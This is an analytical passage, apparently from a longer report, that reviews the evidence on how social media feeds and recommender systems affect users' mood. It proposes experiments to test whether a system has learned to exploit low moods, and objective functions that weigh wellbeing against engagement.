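Earlier experiments had mostly found larger effects. Allcott and colleagues list seven in which people gave up social media for at least a week. The estimates range from 0.02 standard deviations (151 people) to 0.47 (140 people), and their average, weighted by precision, is 0.11. A sample of 140 can reliably detect only a very large effect, so a small study that finds a statistically significant effect has probably overestimated it.

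In *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn’t Improve Mental Health*, the psychologist Christopher Ferguson (2026) argues that even a small benefit is doubtful. He cites three meta-analyses with null or weak results and a preregistered replication that failed to confirm an influential earlier trial. But a weak average effect is compatible with 0.04 or 0.06, and cutting down is a milder change than quitting.

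### Project Mercury

Meta had run its own deactivation study, Project Mercury, with the survey company Nielsen in 2020. The study became public through a lawsuit by US school districts. According to internal documents described in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. A court filing in the case alleges that Meta then cancelled further work and blamed the result on the "existing media narrative" about the company. The filing quotes a staff researcher who insisted the study did show a causal effect on social comparison.

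Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. He argued that people who already believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they quit, which Fast Company quotes him as saying "doesn't show anything about the actual effect of using the platform". According to LegalReader, he also said that Mercury was a pilot to see whether the design could overcome such expectations, and that it could not.

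Expectations can bias any study in which people know they have quit Facebook. Random assignment doesn't remove this bias, because only one group quits, and its members may feel better partly because they expected to. This makes the result uncertain, but it doesn't show that Facebook is harmless, since people may believe that Facebook makes them feel worse because it has done so.

The 2020 election study reduced the problem by having both groups deactivate, but the six-week group knew it had given up more. Allcott and colleagues say they can't rule out that this influenced the answers. Meta could have addressed the objection by asking people beforehand what they expected, then checking whether those who expected no benefit also felt better. The underlying documents were not public when the filing appeared, so outsiders could not judge how strong the pilot was or why it ended. Without the number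 of participants and the size of the effect, Mercury adds little to the published estimates and matters more as evidence of how Meta handled an unwelcome result.

### Changing the order of posts

Deactivating an account removes friends' news, ads and arguments along with the ranking. If contact with friends cheers people up while the ranking brings them down, a deactivation study measures only the net effect. Someone judging an engagement optimizer needs to know what happens when only the ranking changes.

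Smitha Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a chronological feed in 2023, using ratings from about 800 users. The engagement ranking showed people more emotionally charged posts and more hostility towards political opponents. Users said these posts made them feel worse about the other side, and they did not prefer the political posts the ranking picked. The study measured reactions to individual posts, so it can't show whether the feeling lasted.

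In a study published in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to re-order the live X feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. The extension showed some volunteers more posts that expressed hostility towards political opponents or contempt for democratic norms, and showed others fewer. Feelings towards the opposing party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale. Seeing more of these posts also increased anger and sadness straight away.

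This study is the most direct evidence here that ranking can change feelings, because people stayed on the same platform with the same friends. It also weakens the objection about expectations, since volunteers can agree to a changed feed without knowing how it has changed. But it involved one kind of content on one platform during a heated campaign. Anger at a post can also fade before it affects how someone rates her week.

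A longer experiment, part of the same 2020 collaboration with Meta, gave Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. The researchers reported that political attitudes barely changed, but they did not report effects on mood. A similar experiment that also measured momentary affect would show whether the extra time people spend on ranked feeds makes them feel better or worse.

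### When mood also changes what people read

Christopher Kelly and Tali Sharot studied how web browsing affects mood and how mood affects browsing, in just over 1,000 people who shared their browsing history and rated their mood. People who read more negative pages felt worse. The researchers then had some people read negative pages, which lowered their mood. Afterwards, those people chose more negative pages for themselves.

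Allcott and colleagues tested methods like those of the Dutch diary studies on their own experimental data. Comparing different users, or the same users at different times, gave estimates that differed from the experimental result in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign. This supports the earlier doubts about the diary studies.

Two-way influence can also make a feed's effect bigger than a single exposure suggests. Let a be the drop in mood from ten extra negative posts, in standard deviations, and let b be the number of further batches of ten that a person reads for each standard deviation her mood falls. If the loop runs until it settles,

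total drop in mood = a ÷ (1 − ab)

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a is 0.05 and b is 2. The total drop is then 0.056, so the loop adds only about 11%. But a ranker that supplies more of whatever she clicks could raise b to 10, and the total drop would then be 0.1, double what it would be without the loop. A ranker that limits how quickly it follows her clicks would keep b low. Kelly and Sharot's participants chose pages for themselves, so their results don't show what b is for any actual feed.

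### How many people an experiment needs

With effects this small, many experiments are too small to find them. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance.

| True effect (SD) | People needed in each group | A similar estimate |
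|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 71 | The largest of the seven earlier deactivation results |
| 0.11 | 1,300 | The average of those seven |
| 0.06 | 4,400 | Leaving Facebook in 2020 |
| 0.04 | 9,800 | Leaving Instagram in 2020 |
| 0.02 | 39,000 | The main effects on words in the 2012 Facebook experiment |

Detecting an effect half as large requires a sample four times as large. The third round of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge had 3,739 answers. By this standard, an experiment with that many answers could not reliably detect an effect below 0.09, even if it had only two equal groups.

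Taking a rating beforehand can reduce the required sample. If that rating correlates with the final one at r, the required sample is multiplied by 1 − r². At r = 0.7, about 20,000 people in each group would be enough to detect an effect of 0.02, down from 39,000. Poor compliance increases the required sample. If a fifth of the treatment group carries on as before, the average effect shrinks by a fifth, and the number needed in each group rises from 39,000 to about 61,000.

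Platform companies are best placed to run the trials that would settle how feeds affect mood, because a platform can find 39,000 people in an afternoon and outside researchers, who have to recruit and pay participants, usually can't.

### Small averages and long exposure

An average gain of 0.06 standard deviations could mean that everyone gained 0.06, or that 6% of people gained a full standard deviation and the rest gained nothing. In the second case, if the 6% were a random mix of happy and unhappy people, scores in the treatment group would spread about 3% wider, and detecting that would take around 10,000 people in each group. If the people who gained were mostly those who had started lowest, the spread could narrow instead. An examiner should therefore compare the whole distribution between groups, especially the unhappy end.

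Subgroup comparisons are more common but less reliable. In the 2020 study, women aged 18 to 24 gained 0.111 standard deviations from leaving Instagram, more than twice as much as any other group of Instagram users. On Facebook, people aged 35 and over gained the most. Allcott and colleagues had not planned these comparisons, and the evidence that the effect differed among the four groups of Instagram users was borderline (p = 0.062).

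Users who were already unhappy matter most for the response and learning claims. In the 2018 experiment, they benefited more from leaving Facebook than happier users did. The larger study found no significant difference in benefit between the two groups on either platform, and it included no one under 18.

Small shifts can still matter for a population. If 10% of people score badly enough to count as distressed, improving everyone's score by 0.06 would cut that share to about 9%, or a tenth fewer distressed people. Haidt and Rausch argue in *Social media is harming adolescents at a scale large enough* (2026) that the harm to adolescents is big enough to show up in national figures. The deactivation experiments can't confirm this or rule it out, since they had adults quit one at a time. A teenager who quits alone may lose touch with friends who are still on the app, but if a whole class quits,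 they may start meeting in person.

The five-week effect of 0.06 standard deviations is a difference in level, so it can't be multiplied by years of use. There are about ten five-week periods in a year, so multiplying would imply that ten years of Facebook lowers a user's wellbeing by six standard deviations, which is absurd. The time spent at the lower level does add up, as in the welfare integral. If the gain from quitting lasted a full year without fading, it would be worth 0.06 × 52 = 3.1 standard-deviation-weeks. If people adapted and the gain halved every ten weeks, the total would never exceed about 0.9.

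Adaptation also complicates what the experiments measure. Most participants had used these platforms for a long time and may have got used to some of the harm and some of the pleasure, so their response to quitting may not mirror their response to joining. The closest evidence on joining comes from Facebook's staggered arrival at American colleges in 2004 and 2005. One analysis of that rollout found that students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations. Facebook had no news feed then, so ranking can't have been the cause.

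Other harms could grow with time instead of fading, since lost sleep and habits can both build up over weeks. The experiments can't show which pattern is stronger, because the longest lasted only six weeks and ran its main survey only at the end. A better trial would last at least six months and measure mood at several points, including after people return to their feeds.

Feeds therefore have a modest effect on mood. What a feed shows can change anger and sadness within minutes, and giving up a platform for several weeks improves the average adult's mood by roughly 0.04 to 0.09 standard deviations. Young women may gain more from leaving Instagram. Researchers don't yet know how much of that gain comes from avoiding the feed's ranking, or whether it lasts beyond six weeks.

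## Testing whether a system has learned to use low moods

The experiments on feeds and mood test only the effect claim. They don't show whether a system acts differently when a user is low, or whether it has learned to change her mood because this pays. An examiner who has a company's cooperation can test both in five steps:

1. Compare what the same person receives when she is low and when she isn't.
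2. Randomly withhold the signals that could reveal her state, and see whether what she receives in low moments changes.
3. Randomize when messages reach her.
4. Follow her mood and her use afterwards.
5. Compare a short-horizon version of the system with a long-horizon one.

The first three steps test the response claim, and the last two test the learning claim. If the effects are as small as those of feeds on mood, measuring the average effect will require thousands of users.

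### Comparing the same person's low and ordinary moments

The examiner needs mood ratings from experience sampling and a log of what the system recommended. A moment counts as low when the user's rating is well below her own average, so the test compares each user with herself rather than gloomy people with cheerful ones.

Low moments may cluster at certain hours, which can create a false difference. Suppose the examiner records the share of bleak clips in 90 of one woman's sessions (the numbers are invented).

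| Time | Low sessions | Ordinary sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Evening | 20% bleak (10 sessions) | 18% bleak (40 sessions) |
| After midnight | 32% bleak (30 sessions) | 30% bleak (10 sessions) |
| All sessions | 29% bleak | 20% bleak |

Overall, her feed looks much bleaker when she is low, but at any given time of day the difference is only two points. The rest of the gap arises because her feed is bleaker after midnight whatever her mood, and she is low more often then.

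The main confounder is that people who feel low may look for negative content themselves. In *Web-browsing patterns reflect and shape mood and mental health*, Kelly and Sharot (2024) found that people who had just read negative pages then chose pages that scored about 30% higher for negative language than those chosen by people who had read neutral pages. Recommendation algorithms may have influenced some of those choices, but the two groups differed only in what they had just read.

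An examiner can reduce this problem by leaving out anything the user searched for and looking only at the first batch of clips in each session, which the app fetches before she has swiped. If that batch is bleaker when she is low, her choices in that session can't be the reason, though her choices earlier in the day still could be.

The examiner can also measure how much the system adds to a user's own taste. If the app inserts a few randomly chosen clips into every session, the examiner can see what she watches when the ranker hasn't picked the clips. Suppose she finishes 30% of the random bleak clips when she is low and 20% otherwise, so her interest is one and a half times as high when she is low. If the ranker shows her three times as many bleak clips at those times, it is amplifying her interest and not just matching it.

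### Unhappy users whose feeds differ

Meta has compared the feeds of happier and unhappier users, but the published results compare different people rather than the same person in different moods. Deccan Chronicle's *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*, a Reuters story from October 2025, describes an internal study of 1,149 teenagers. During the 2023–24 school year, Meta asked them how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Its researchers then manually sampled what the teenagers had seen over three months.

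| Share of what they saw | 223 teenagers who often felt bad | The others |
|---|---|---|
| "Eating disorder adjacent" content | 10.5% | 3.3% |
| Mature themes, risky behaviour, cruelty and suffering | 27% | 13.6% |

The first category covered posts that prominently displayed certain body parts, explicitly judged body types, or dealt with disordered eating or negative body image. Of every 200 posts they saw, the unhappier group saw about 21 in this category and the others about 7.

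Meta's researchers wrote that they could not establish the causal direction, because teenagers who felt bad might be seeking the material out. Jenny Radesky, a pediatrician who reviewed the study for Reuters, thought it supported the idea that Instagram profiles vulnerable teenagers and feeds them more harmful content. She pointed out that much of what people see comes from the feed rather than search. That makes deliberate searching a weaker explanation, but a teenager can also seek out content by pausing on it. The posts may have made some teenagers feel worse, and sex, age or another factor could affect both what they see and how they feel.

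The study also measured a lasting tendency to feel bad after using the app. It can't show whether a teenager's feed changed on her worse days. Meta could have checked this by surveying the same teenagers every week and separating posts the ranker chose from posts by accounts they followed.

The study also found that Meta's screening tools, designed to catch rule-breaking posts, missed 98.5% of the sensitive content that the company thought might be unsuitable for teenagers. A filter can't remove this content unless it has been labeled as sensitive, but a ranker can still show someone more of it. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the research showed the company's commitment to improving its products, and that since July 2025 the company had halved the amount of age-restricted content it shows teenagers.

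In *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?*, Griffiths, Harris and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern on TikTok. They analysed 1.03 million videos delivered in one month to 42 people with eating disorders and 49 healthy controls. According to *How Social Media Targets Women With Eating Disorders*, the feeds of people with eating disorders delivered 335% more dieting videos, 146% more appearance-oriented ones and 142% more exercise ones.

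These people were only slightly more likely than the controls to engage actively with dieting videos. *TikTok and Eating Disorders* (Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain, 2026) suggests that the feed was responding to passive signals such as watch time. That fits the data, but they may still have been seeking out dieting videos, since someone can watch one to the end without "liking" it.

The review also reports that both groups used TikTok for about the same amount of time, although those with eating disorders found it harder to stop. The study therefore gives no sign that showing them this content increased their time on TikTok, but with fewer than a hundred participants, it could have missed a modest increase. The review found few studies that followed the same TikTok users over time, and the two it describes had too few participants or didn't separate changes within a person from differences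 between people.

### What test accounts can show

Test accounts let researchers control behaviour that they can only observe in real users. In *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026) ran 30 new TikTok accounts for the first week of January 2026. On the first day, half searched for phrases such as "I feel depressed and lonely" and the other half for phrases such as "depression help". A language model then operated the accounts, scrolling through 40 videos a day in one of three ways.

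| How the account behaved | Share of feed about mental health |
|---|---|
| Watched mental health videos for 25 extra seconds and skipped the rest | About 45% |
| Watched every video for 6 to 8 seconds | 16–20% |
| Skipped mental health videos and watched the rest for longer | 11–13% |

The wording of the first search made little difference to these shares. But among accounts that lingered on mental health videos, those that first searched for help received more supportive than harmful content, while those whose first search expressed distress received more harmful than supportive content. All the groups received some potentially harmful videos.

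Jamie and colleagues conclude that one search has a lasting effect on a feed, even for accounts that later avoid the subject. Their experiment can't establish this because every account made a search, and an account that never searched might also have received some mental health videos. The classifier that labelled the videos was also imperfect, scoring 65% for detecting harmful content on a sample of 100 videos, where 100% is perfect agreement with a human. The finding that watch time strongly affects the feed is more reliable because the differences are large.

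An older investigation, the Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design*, found that Instagram suggested accounts filled with pictures of underweight women to users who seemed interested in becoming thin. Many of the accounts openly encouraged anorexia or bulimia, and some gave target weights as low as 77 pounds.

These test accounts had no moods and lingered on sad videos because they were instructed to. An audit like this can show how the feed responds to lingering, but not whether people linger more when they feel low, whether the videos make them feel worse, or whether feeling worse makes them use the app more.

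Researchers could make such audits more informative by copying real behaviour. A volunteer would rate her mood while an app recorded her pauses and swipes. One set of test accounts would then replay her behaviour from low days, and another set would replay her behaviour from ordinary days. A difference between the two sets of feeds would show that the ranker responds to something she does differently when she is low. The replays would become less realistic over time, because each account would soon receive clips she never saw.

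### Withholding signals and changing the timing

A company can run a cleaner test on real users by changing what its ranker receives. In a random half of sessions, the ranker gets the user's true recent activity. In the other half, it gets values from one of her ordinary days at the same hour. Substituting values is better than leaving the inputs blank, because a ranker may behave strangely when data are missing. The shares of bleak clips in this table are invented:

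| What the ranker receives | Low moments | Ordinary moments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True recent activity | 34% | 22% | 12 points |
| Activity from an ordinary day | 25% | 21% | 4 points |

Eight of the 12 points depend on the signals that the company withheld. The other four could come from inputs it left in place, such as a sad song she shared that morning. The result would establish that the system treats her differently in low moments because of these signals. It wouldn't show that the ranker contains anything like a concept of sadness, since the same signals could also indicate a long train journey.

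The company should first run this test without retraining the ranker. A ranker retrained without the signals may learn to get the same information from other inputs. That would be worth knowing before removing the signals permanently, but it wouldn't explain what the current ranker does.

A company can test whether its system disproportionately sends notifications when users feel low by sending a random tenth of the notifications at random daytime hours, rather than when the system chooses. If a user feels low for 20% of the day, about 20% of the randomly timed notifications should arrive when she feels low. If 35% of the notifications timed by the system during the same hours arrive when she feels low, the system is reaching her in low moods much more often than random timing would.

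To find out what those alerts do, the company can randomly hold some of them back. This is safer than sending extra messages to people who feel bad, and it gives a fair comparison between low moments with and without an alert. The company should exclude people who have asked for no contact and let everyone else leave the test at any time.

### Following mood and comparing horizons

To test whether a system has learned to use low moods, the examiner has to follow people after the system acts. Mood prompts should continue whether or not the person opens the app, and the usage log should cover at least the following week.

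Certain clips can raise use by lowering mood only if the users whose mood they lower are also users who scroll more when they are low. Separate averages for the clips' effect on mood and for mood's effect on use can't establish this. Suppose the clips lower the mood of half the users, but only the other half scroll more when they are low. On average, the clips would lower mood and low mood would raise use, even though the clips gained the company nothing through anyone's mood.

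The last step looks for a system that gives up use now and gains more later by lowering mood, as the long-horizon optimizer did in the example with two moods. Suppose a company flips a coin each evening for users in an ordinary mood, to decide whether a short-horizon or a long-horizon version runs their feed that night. For the next six days the short-horizon version serves everyone, so any later difference comes from that one evening. Again with invented numbers:

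| Version that evening | Minutes that evening | Mood next day (out of 10) | Minutes over the next six days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon | 30 | 6.0 | 180 |
| Long-horizon | 27 | 5.6 | 190 |

The long-horizon version gives up 3 minutes and gains 10, and people feel worse the next day. This looks like the pattern in the learning claim, but the lower mood may not have caused the gain. The long-horizon version might have started people on a gripping serial that kept them awake and brought them back for the next part.

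The examiner therefore needs a separate estimate of how mood affects use. The examiner can get one by having people read sad or neutral pages outside the app, as Kelly and Sharot did, and then recording how long they use the app. If a one-point drop in mood adds 20 minutes over six days, the drop of 0.4 accounts for 8 of the 10 extra minutes. The other 2 wouldn't make up for the 3 minutes lost on the first evening, so the choice increases total use only because people feel worse.

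Retraining can check this more directly. The company subtracts the estimated effect of mood from the reward:

adjusted reward = minutes − 20 × (drop in mood)

If the retrained system stops choosing the content that lowers mood, the original system had learned to choose it because low mood increased engagement. But if the lower mood accounts for only 4 of the 10 extra minutes, the other 6 more than make up for the first evening's loss. The retrained system would then probably keep choosing the same content, and the drop in mood would be a side effect.

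A system can also learn to use low moods without losing any engagement on the first evening, because the same content might hold people longer that evening, lower their mood and hold them longer the next day. In that case, only retraining the system can show whether it learned to use low moods or lowers mood as a side effect.

The comparison also requires a version that really is short-horizon, so managers shouldn't have chosen it for its user retention, and each version should learn only from its own group of users.

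### The sleep reminders that kept people up

A large experiment in China suggests how a recommender can learn from a brief change to its feed. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign that ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022 on a short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded friendly clips, mostly under 30 seconds, telling viewers it was late and time to sleep.

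The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to the campaign. When one of them was watching between 1 and 5 a.m., the ranker added a small constant to the score of each reminder:

score = usual score + b

The platform did not tell the researchers the value of b. A higher score made a reminder more likely to appear but didn't guarantee it, and the boost ended once a user had received one reminder. Luo and colleagues analysed 100,000 users from the campaign group and 100,000 from the control group. In the campaign group, 18.5% received at least one reminder, compared with 2.3% of the controls.

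The reminders had the opposite of their intended effect. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the campaign group and overall use was 2.18% higher. These averages include people who never saw a reminder. Luo and colleagues estimate that late-night use rose by 93% among people who received a reminder only because of the campaign.

That is a surprisingly large effect for one short clip. According to the paper, the change was at most one in 400 of the videos a user receives in a day. A single boosted reminder was closer to one in 3,000 of the videos received over the eight days.

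The effect on late-night use was 6.9% in the first week after the campaign and still 3.6% in the eighth. Overall use was about 0.8% to 1% higher for six weeks, but the difference was significant at the 5% level in only three of them. The estimates for the campaign week treat each user's eight days as if they came from eight different people, so they look more precise than they are. The weekly estimates avoid this problem, and the late-night effect is clear in every week.

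Luo and colleagues attribute the result to what the recommender learned. They argue that before the campaign it showed some users too little celebrity content, so it had little chance to learn that they liked it. The reminders made it show them more. They watched, the system updated its estimates of their tastes, and their feeds stayed more appealing after the boost ended.

Several findings support this account:

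- The mix of recommended videos changed for at least eight weeks. Games and anime gained share, while books and current affairs lost it.
- Categories gained more if, before the campaign, they had often appeared in the feeds of people who liked celebrity content.
- Use of live streams, which the short-video ranker doesn't control, did not change.
- People who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. during the campaign showed no effect.

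Luo and colleagues also report that the share of celebrity videos rose most for people who had been getting a moderate number of them, about whom the system had the most to learn. But none of the differences between these groups was statistically significant, so this finding adds little evidence.

The main rival explanation is that the reminders worked as advertisements. A friendly message from a star might make people want more celebrity videos, whatever the recommender learned. To test this, Luo and colleagues looked at the share of recommended videos that people watched. It rose in almost every category. If the reminders had worked as advertisements, the rise should have been larger in categories more closely linked to celebrity content, but it was not significantly related to that link. They acknowledge that the clips could still have made people fonder of the platform in general, although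 the absence of any change in live streams is evidence against this.

A change in sleeping habits could also explain part of the result. The reminders may have amused people enough to keep them up, and some may then have got used to staying up. The ranker takes the time of day into account, so people who watched more at night could have received a different mix even if the ranker had learned nothing new about their tastes. Games gained far more share than celebrity videos, which fits this explanation at least as well. Luo and colleagues argue that habit would repeat people's old viewing patterns instead of changing the mix across 38 categories, but that argument is weaker if the habit involves a new time of day. The platform could have distinguished between these explanations by freezing the ranker's updates for half of the campaign group.

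The experiment does not show that the system targeted mood. Nobody measured how users felt, and Luo and colleagues leave the effect on welfare open. Staff chose the hours, and the boost was the same for every user in the campaign group watching then. Even if the researchers' explanation is right, the system learned that some people like celebrities and related entertainment, not that tired or unhappy people are easier to keep watching.

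The result matters for anyone running the five tests because people's responses to a test message can become training data, so a test can change the system it is meant to measure. The company should keep those responses out of training, or run the test long enough to see what the system learns from them.

### What outsiders can obtain

Outside researchers can attempt the first step with donated data. European law entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds on them, and they can pass it on. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) invited 1,590 survey participants to donate their TikTok files. The viewing history in these files covered the last 180 days and contained only a link to each video and the time it started.

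Researchers have to infer how long someone watched a video from when the next one started. If one video starts at 1:10:00 and the next at 1:10:12, the viewer spent at most 12 seconds on the first. The last video of a session has no such limit. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) gives the example of a user who watched one video for 12 seconds and the next for an unknown time.

Researchers could combine these files with mood prompts to see whether someone's feed changes when she is low. The viewing history doesn't list the videos that the ranker considered and rejected, so they couldn't tell how much of the change came from which videos were available that day.

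Europeans may also be able to run a rough version of the second step. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires the largest ones to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), which give the EU data protection authorities' interpretation of the rules, state that a platform should not keep collecting and processing a user's data for profiling while this option is on.

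A volunteer could toss a coin each week to decide whether to use her feed with profiling on or off, and rate her mood throughout. If the feed gets bleaker when her mood is low, but only in weeks with profiling on, the profiling is probably responsible. But turning profiling off removes everything the system knows about her tastes as well as signs of her mood, and she would know which feed she had.

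The later steps need data from inside the company. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, researchers can request publicly accessible data from the platform, but a regulator must vet them before they can get non-public data. Applicants have to check whether public data would meet their needs before they apply for vetting, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access* by Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator responsible for most of the large platforms.

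Progress on the second route has been slow. It opened in October 2025 (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most concerned social media, focusing on subjects such as illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features.

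Four months later, regulators had still approved none, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), which includes notes on a conference talk by the data researcher Katrin Weller. Applicants don't have to be based in the EU, but they must belong to an academic institution, have no commercial interests and study a systemic risk to the EU. They must also apply separately for each platform.

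Other sources of data have closed. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, notes that Twitter withdrew free research access in 2023 and that Meta shut CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, a year later. Meta has agreed to new limits on late-night use for American teenagers, and Boutopoulou asks who will be able to check whether they work.

A successful application under Article 40 would provide data but not a new experiment. Researchers have therefore asked for the results of the A/B tests that platforms already run, in which random groups of users get different versions of a feature. A test that compared two horizons or two alert schedules would include the random assignment required for the third and fifth steps. If some users had also rated their mood at the time, researchers could look for the pattern described in the learning claim without changing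 anyone's feed.

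## Writing an objective that counts wellbeing over time

If tests show that a system has learned to lower its users' moods, removing one signal or one kind of content may not help for long, because the reward that produced the behaviour remains. The company has to change the reward, most directly by adding wellbeing to it. That requires a way to total mood over time and a decision about how much weight to give mood relative to minutes of use.

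### The welfare integral in the two-mood example

The welfare integral adds up mood over time. To serve as an objective, it also needs a horizon and a discount rate:

W = ∫₀ᵀ e^(−ρt) m(t) dt

where m(t) is the user's mood at time t, T is how far ahead the system counts, and ρ is the discount rate. With one rating a day this becomes m₀ + γm₁ + γ²m₂ and so on up to day T, where γ = e^(−ρ). If ρ is 1% a day, her mood in 69 days counts half as much as her mood today. Companies usually have financial reasons to discount later minutes. It is harder to justify discounting later moods, since a miserable evening in March is as bad for her as one in January, so a designer might use a lower rate for mood.

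In the two-mood example, let a good day score +1 and a low day −1. The reward for each day is then

reward = minutes + w × mood

where w is the weight on wellbeing, in minutes per unit of mood. Without discounting, the four policies earn these averages:

| Policy | Minutes a day | Average mood | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always absorbing | 48.3 | −0.33 | 48.3 − 0.33w |
| Restorative when good, absorbing when low | 40 | +0.33 | 40 + 0.33w |
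| Always restorative | 31.25 | +0.75 | 31.25 + 0.75w |
| Absorbing when good, restorative when low | 30.5 | +0.27 | 30.5 + 0.27w |

Always showing absorbing content is best until the weight w reaches 12.5. Between 12.5 and 21, the best policy shows absorbing content only when she is low, and above 21 it always shows restorative content. Turning a low day into a good one is a change of two units, so a weight of 12.5 means giving up 25 minutes of use for each low day avoided, and a weight of 21 means giving up 42.

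Discounting moves these thresholds in opposite directions. If γ applies to both minutes and mood, they become

first threshold = 20.8 − 8.3/γ

second threshold = 1 + 20/γ

At γ = 0.5, the required weights are 4.2 and 41. A system that discounts the future this heavily needs only a light weight to stop it lowering her mood on good days, because it has less to gain from her later scrolling. But it needs a heavy weight before it helps her out of a low mood, because that means giving up 20 minutes today for a later benefit. A short horizon has a similar effect. Without discounting, a system that counts only today and tomorrow needs a weight of 35 before it shows her restorative content on a low day.

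For a short-horizon ranker, with γ at zero, no weight works. Her mood today doesn't depend on what the ranker shows her today, so the mood term is the same whatever it picks. The company can fix this by scoring content on a forecast:

score = minutes today + w × expected mood tomorrow

On a low day, absorbing content scores 60 − 0.6w and restorative content scores 40 + 0.4w, so restorative content scores higher once w is above 20. On good days it scores higher at any weight. With w above 20, the ranker therefore gets the best result for her without being trained to plan. It also fails more safely. If the weight is too small, a long-horizon optimizer will lower her mood as part of its plan, while this ranker will at worst keep showing absorbing content when she is already low.

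### Inferring value from what people do

Few companies can ask every user about their mood every day, so most proposals replace the mood term with something easier to observe. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2023) shows why this is difficult, using the example of a "smart pantry" that learns what to stock from what its owner eats. The owner wants to eat fewer Doritos but can't resist them, and used to manage this by buying only a few small bags. Because the bags are always empty, the pantry orders bigger ones, which makes it harder for the owner to eat less.

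More data would help the pantry predict what people eat, but not what they want. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare inferring preferences from behaviour to using sonar. A submarine's crew can turn echo times into distances only because physics explains how sound travels through water, and a designer likewise needs a theory of how preferences lead to behaviour. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) also argue for basing algorithms on psychology in *Human bias in algorithm design*.

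A user's deliberate choices, such as which accounts to follow, might be better evidence of what she wants than the clips she finishes late at night. Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe an audit of Facebook that suggests this. The feed ranked posts lower if they came from friends of a different race (in the United States) or religion (in India), even though users said they valued those friends' posts just as much. Facebook's friend suggestions, where people choose more deliberately, didn't show this pattern.

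Retention is the simplest substitute, since companies already track it, but as the two-mood example showed, it protects users only if low moods make them leave. Another option is to survey a sample of users, train a model to predict everyone else's answers, and rank by the predictions. There is some evidence that asking people helps. *Recommendation and Temptation* reports that in the Twitter study by Milli and colleagues, political posts chosen by stated preference caused less negative emotion and more satisfaction than posts chosen by engagement. But those were reactions to single posts, and the predictions can be poor. The platform that reported a correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers would often misjudge what a particular user thought of a particular post.

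Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, use the timing of return visits instead. They assume that a session brings people back in two ways. Impulse brings them back soon and fades fast, while the value they got from the session fades slowly. A session t days ago adds this much to the current rate of visits:

α₁β₁e^(−β₁t) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂t)

Here α₁ and α₂ are the numbers of extra visits that the session causes through impulse and through value, and β₁ and β₂ are the rates at which the two effects fade. The main simulations set β₁ to 4 and β₂ to 1. If time is in days, 98% of the visits due to impulse come within a day, compared with 63% of those due to value. The method fits this curve to a user's visits, estimates which content has the slower-fading effect, and recommends more of it.

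Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data can separate the effects of impulse and value if the model is right. In their simulations, ranking by estimated value gave users the highest value possible. When impulse and value conflicted even slightly, ranking by a mixture of the two gave users little more than half as much. The method failed when both effects faded at the same speed.

It also needs a great deal of data. The test that varied the fading speeds used more than a million sessions from one simulated user, which would take a real person 280 years at ten sessions a day. The paper suggests pooling similar users, which would reduce the data needed from each one. The assumption that what a user sees doesn't depend on when she visited before is a harder problem, because any ranker that uses her session history violates it.

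The method could make matters worse for users with low moods or strong habits. It treats a lasting effect as a sign of value, but a low mood can last for days and a habit for months. If bleak clips leave a user feeling low all week, and she opens the app every night as a result, the model will assign the clips lasting value. Agarwal and colleagues say they do not model long-term addiction, and they warn that rewarding a system for daily active users could lead it to rely on impulse to bring people back.

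### Breaks, temptation and what else she could be doing

A system can also improve someone's evening by showing her less. Saig and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, adapt the equations that ecologists use for predators and prey. Use of the app is the predator and the user's interest is the prey. Heavy use eats up interest, use then collapses, and interest recovers. If the system answers a share p of her requests with a suggestion to take a break, her requests settle at a rate proportional to

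[1 ÷ (1 − p)] × [1 − a ÷ (1 − p)]

where a is the speed at which her use fades by itself, divided by the speed at which recommendations build it up. The best share of breaks is 1 − 2a, or none if a is at least a half.

For a user with a = 0.4, the formula gives 0.6 without breaks and 0.625 when breaks replace a fifth of the recommendations, so she opens the app about 4% more often. But the formula counts every request, including those that get a break, and the amount of content she sees falls from 0.6 to 0.5. This might suit her very well, but a company that sells ads beside the content would show her fewer of them.

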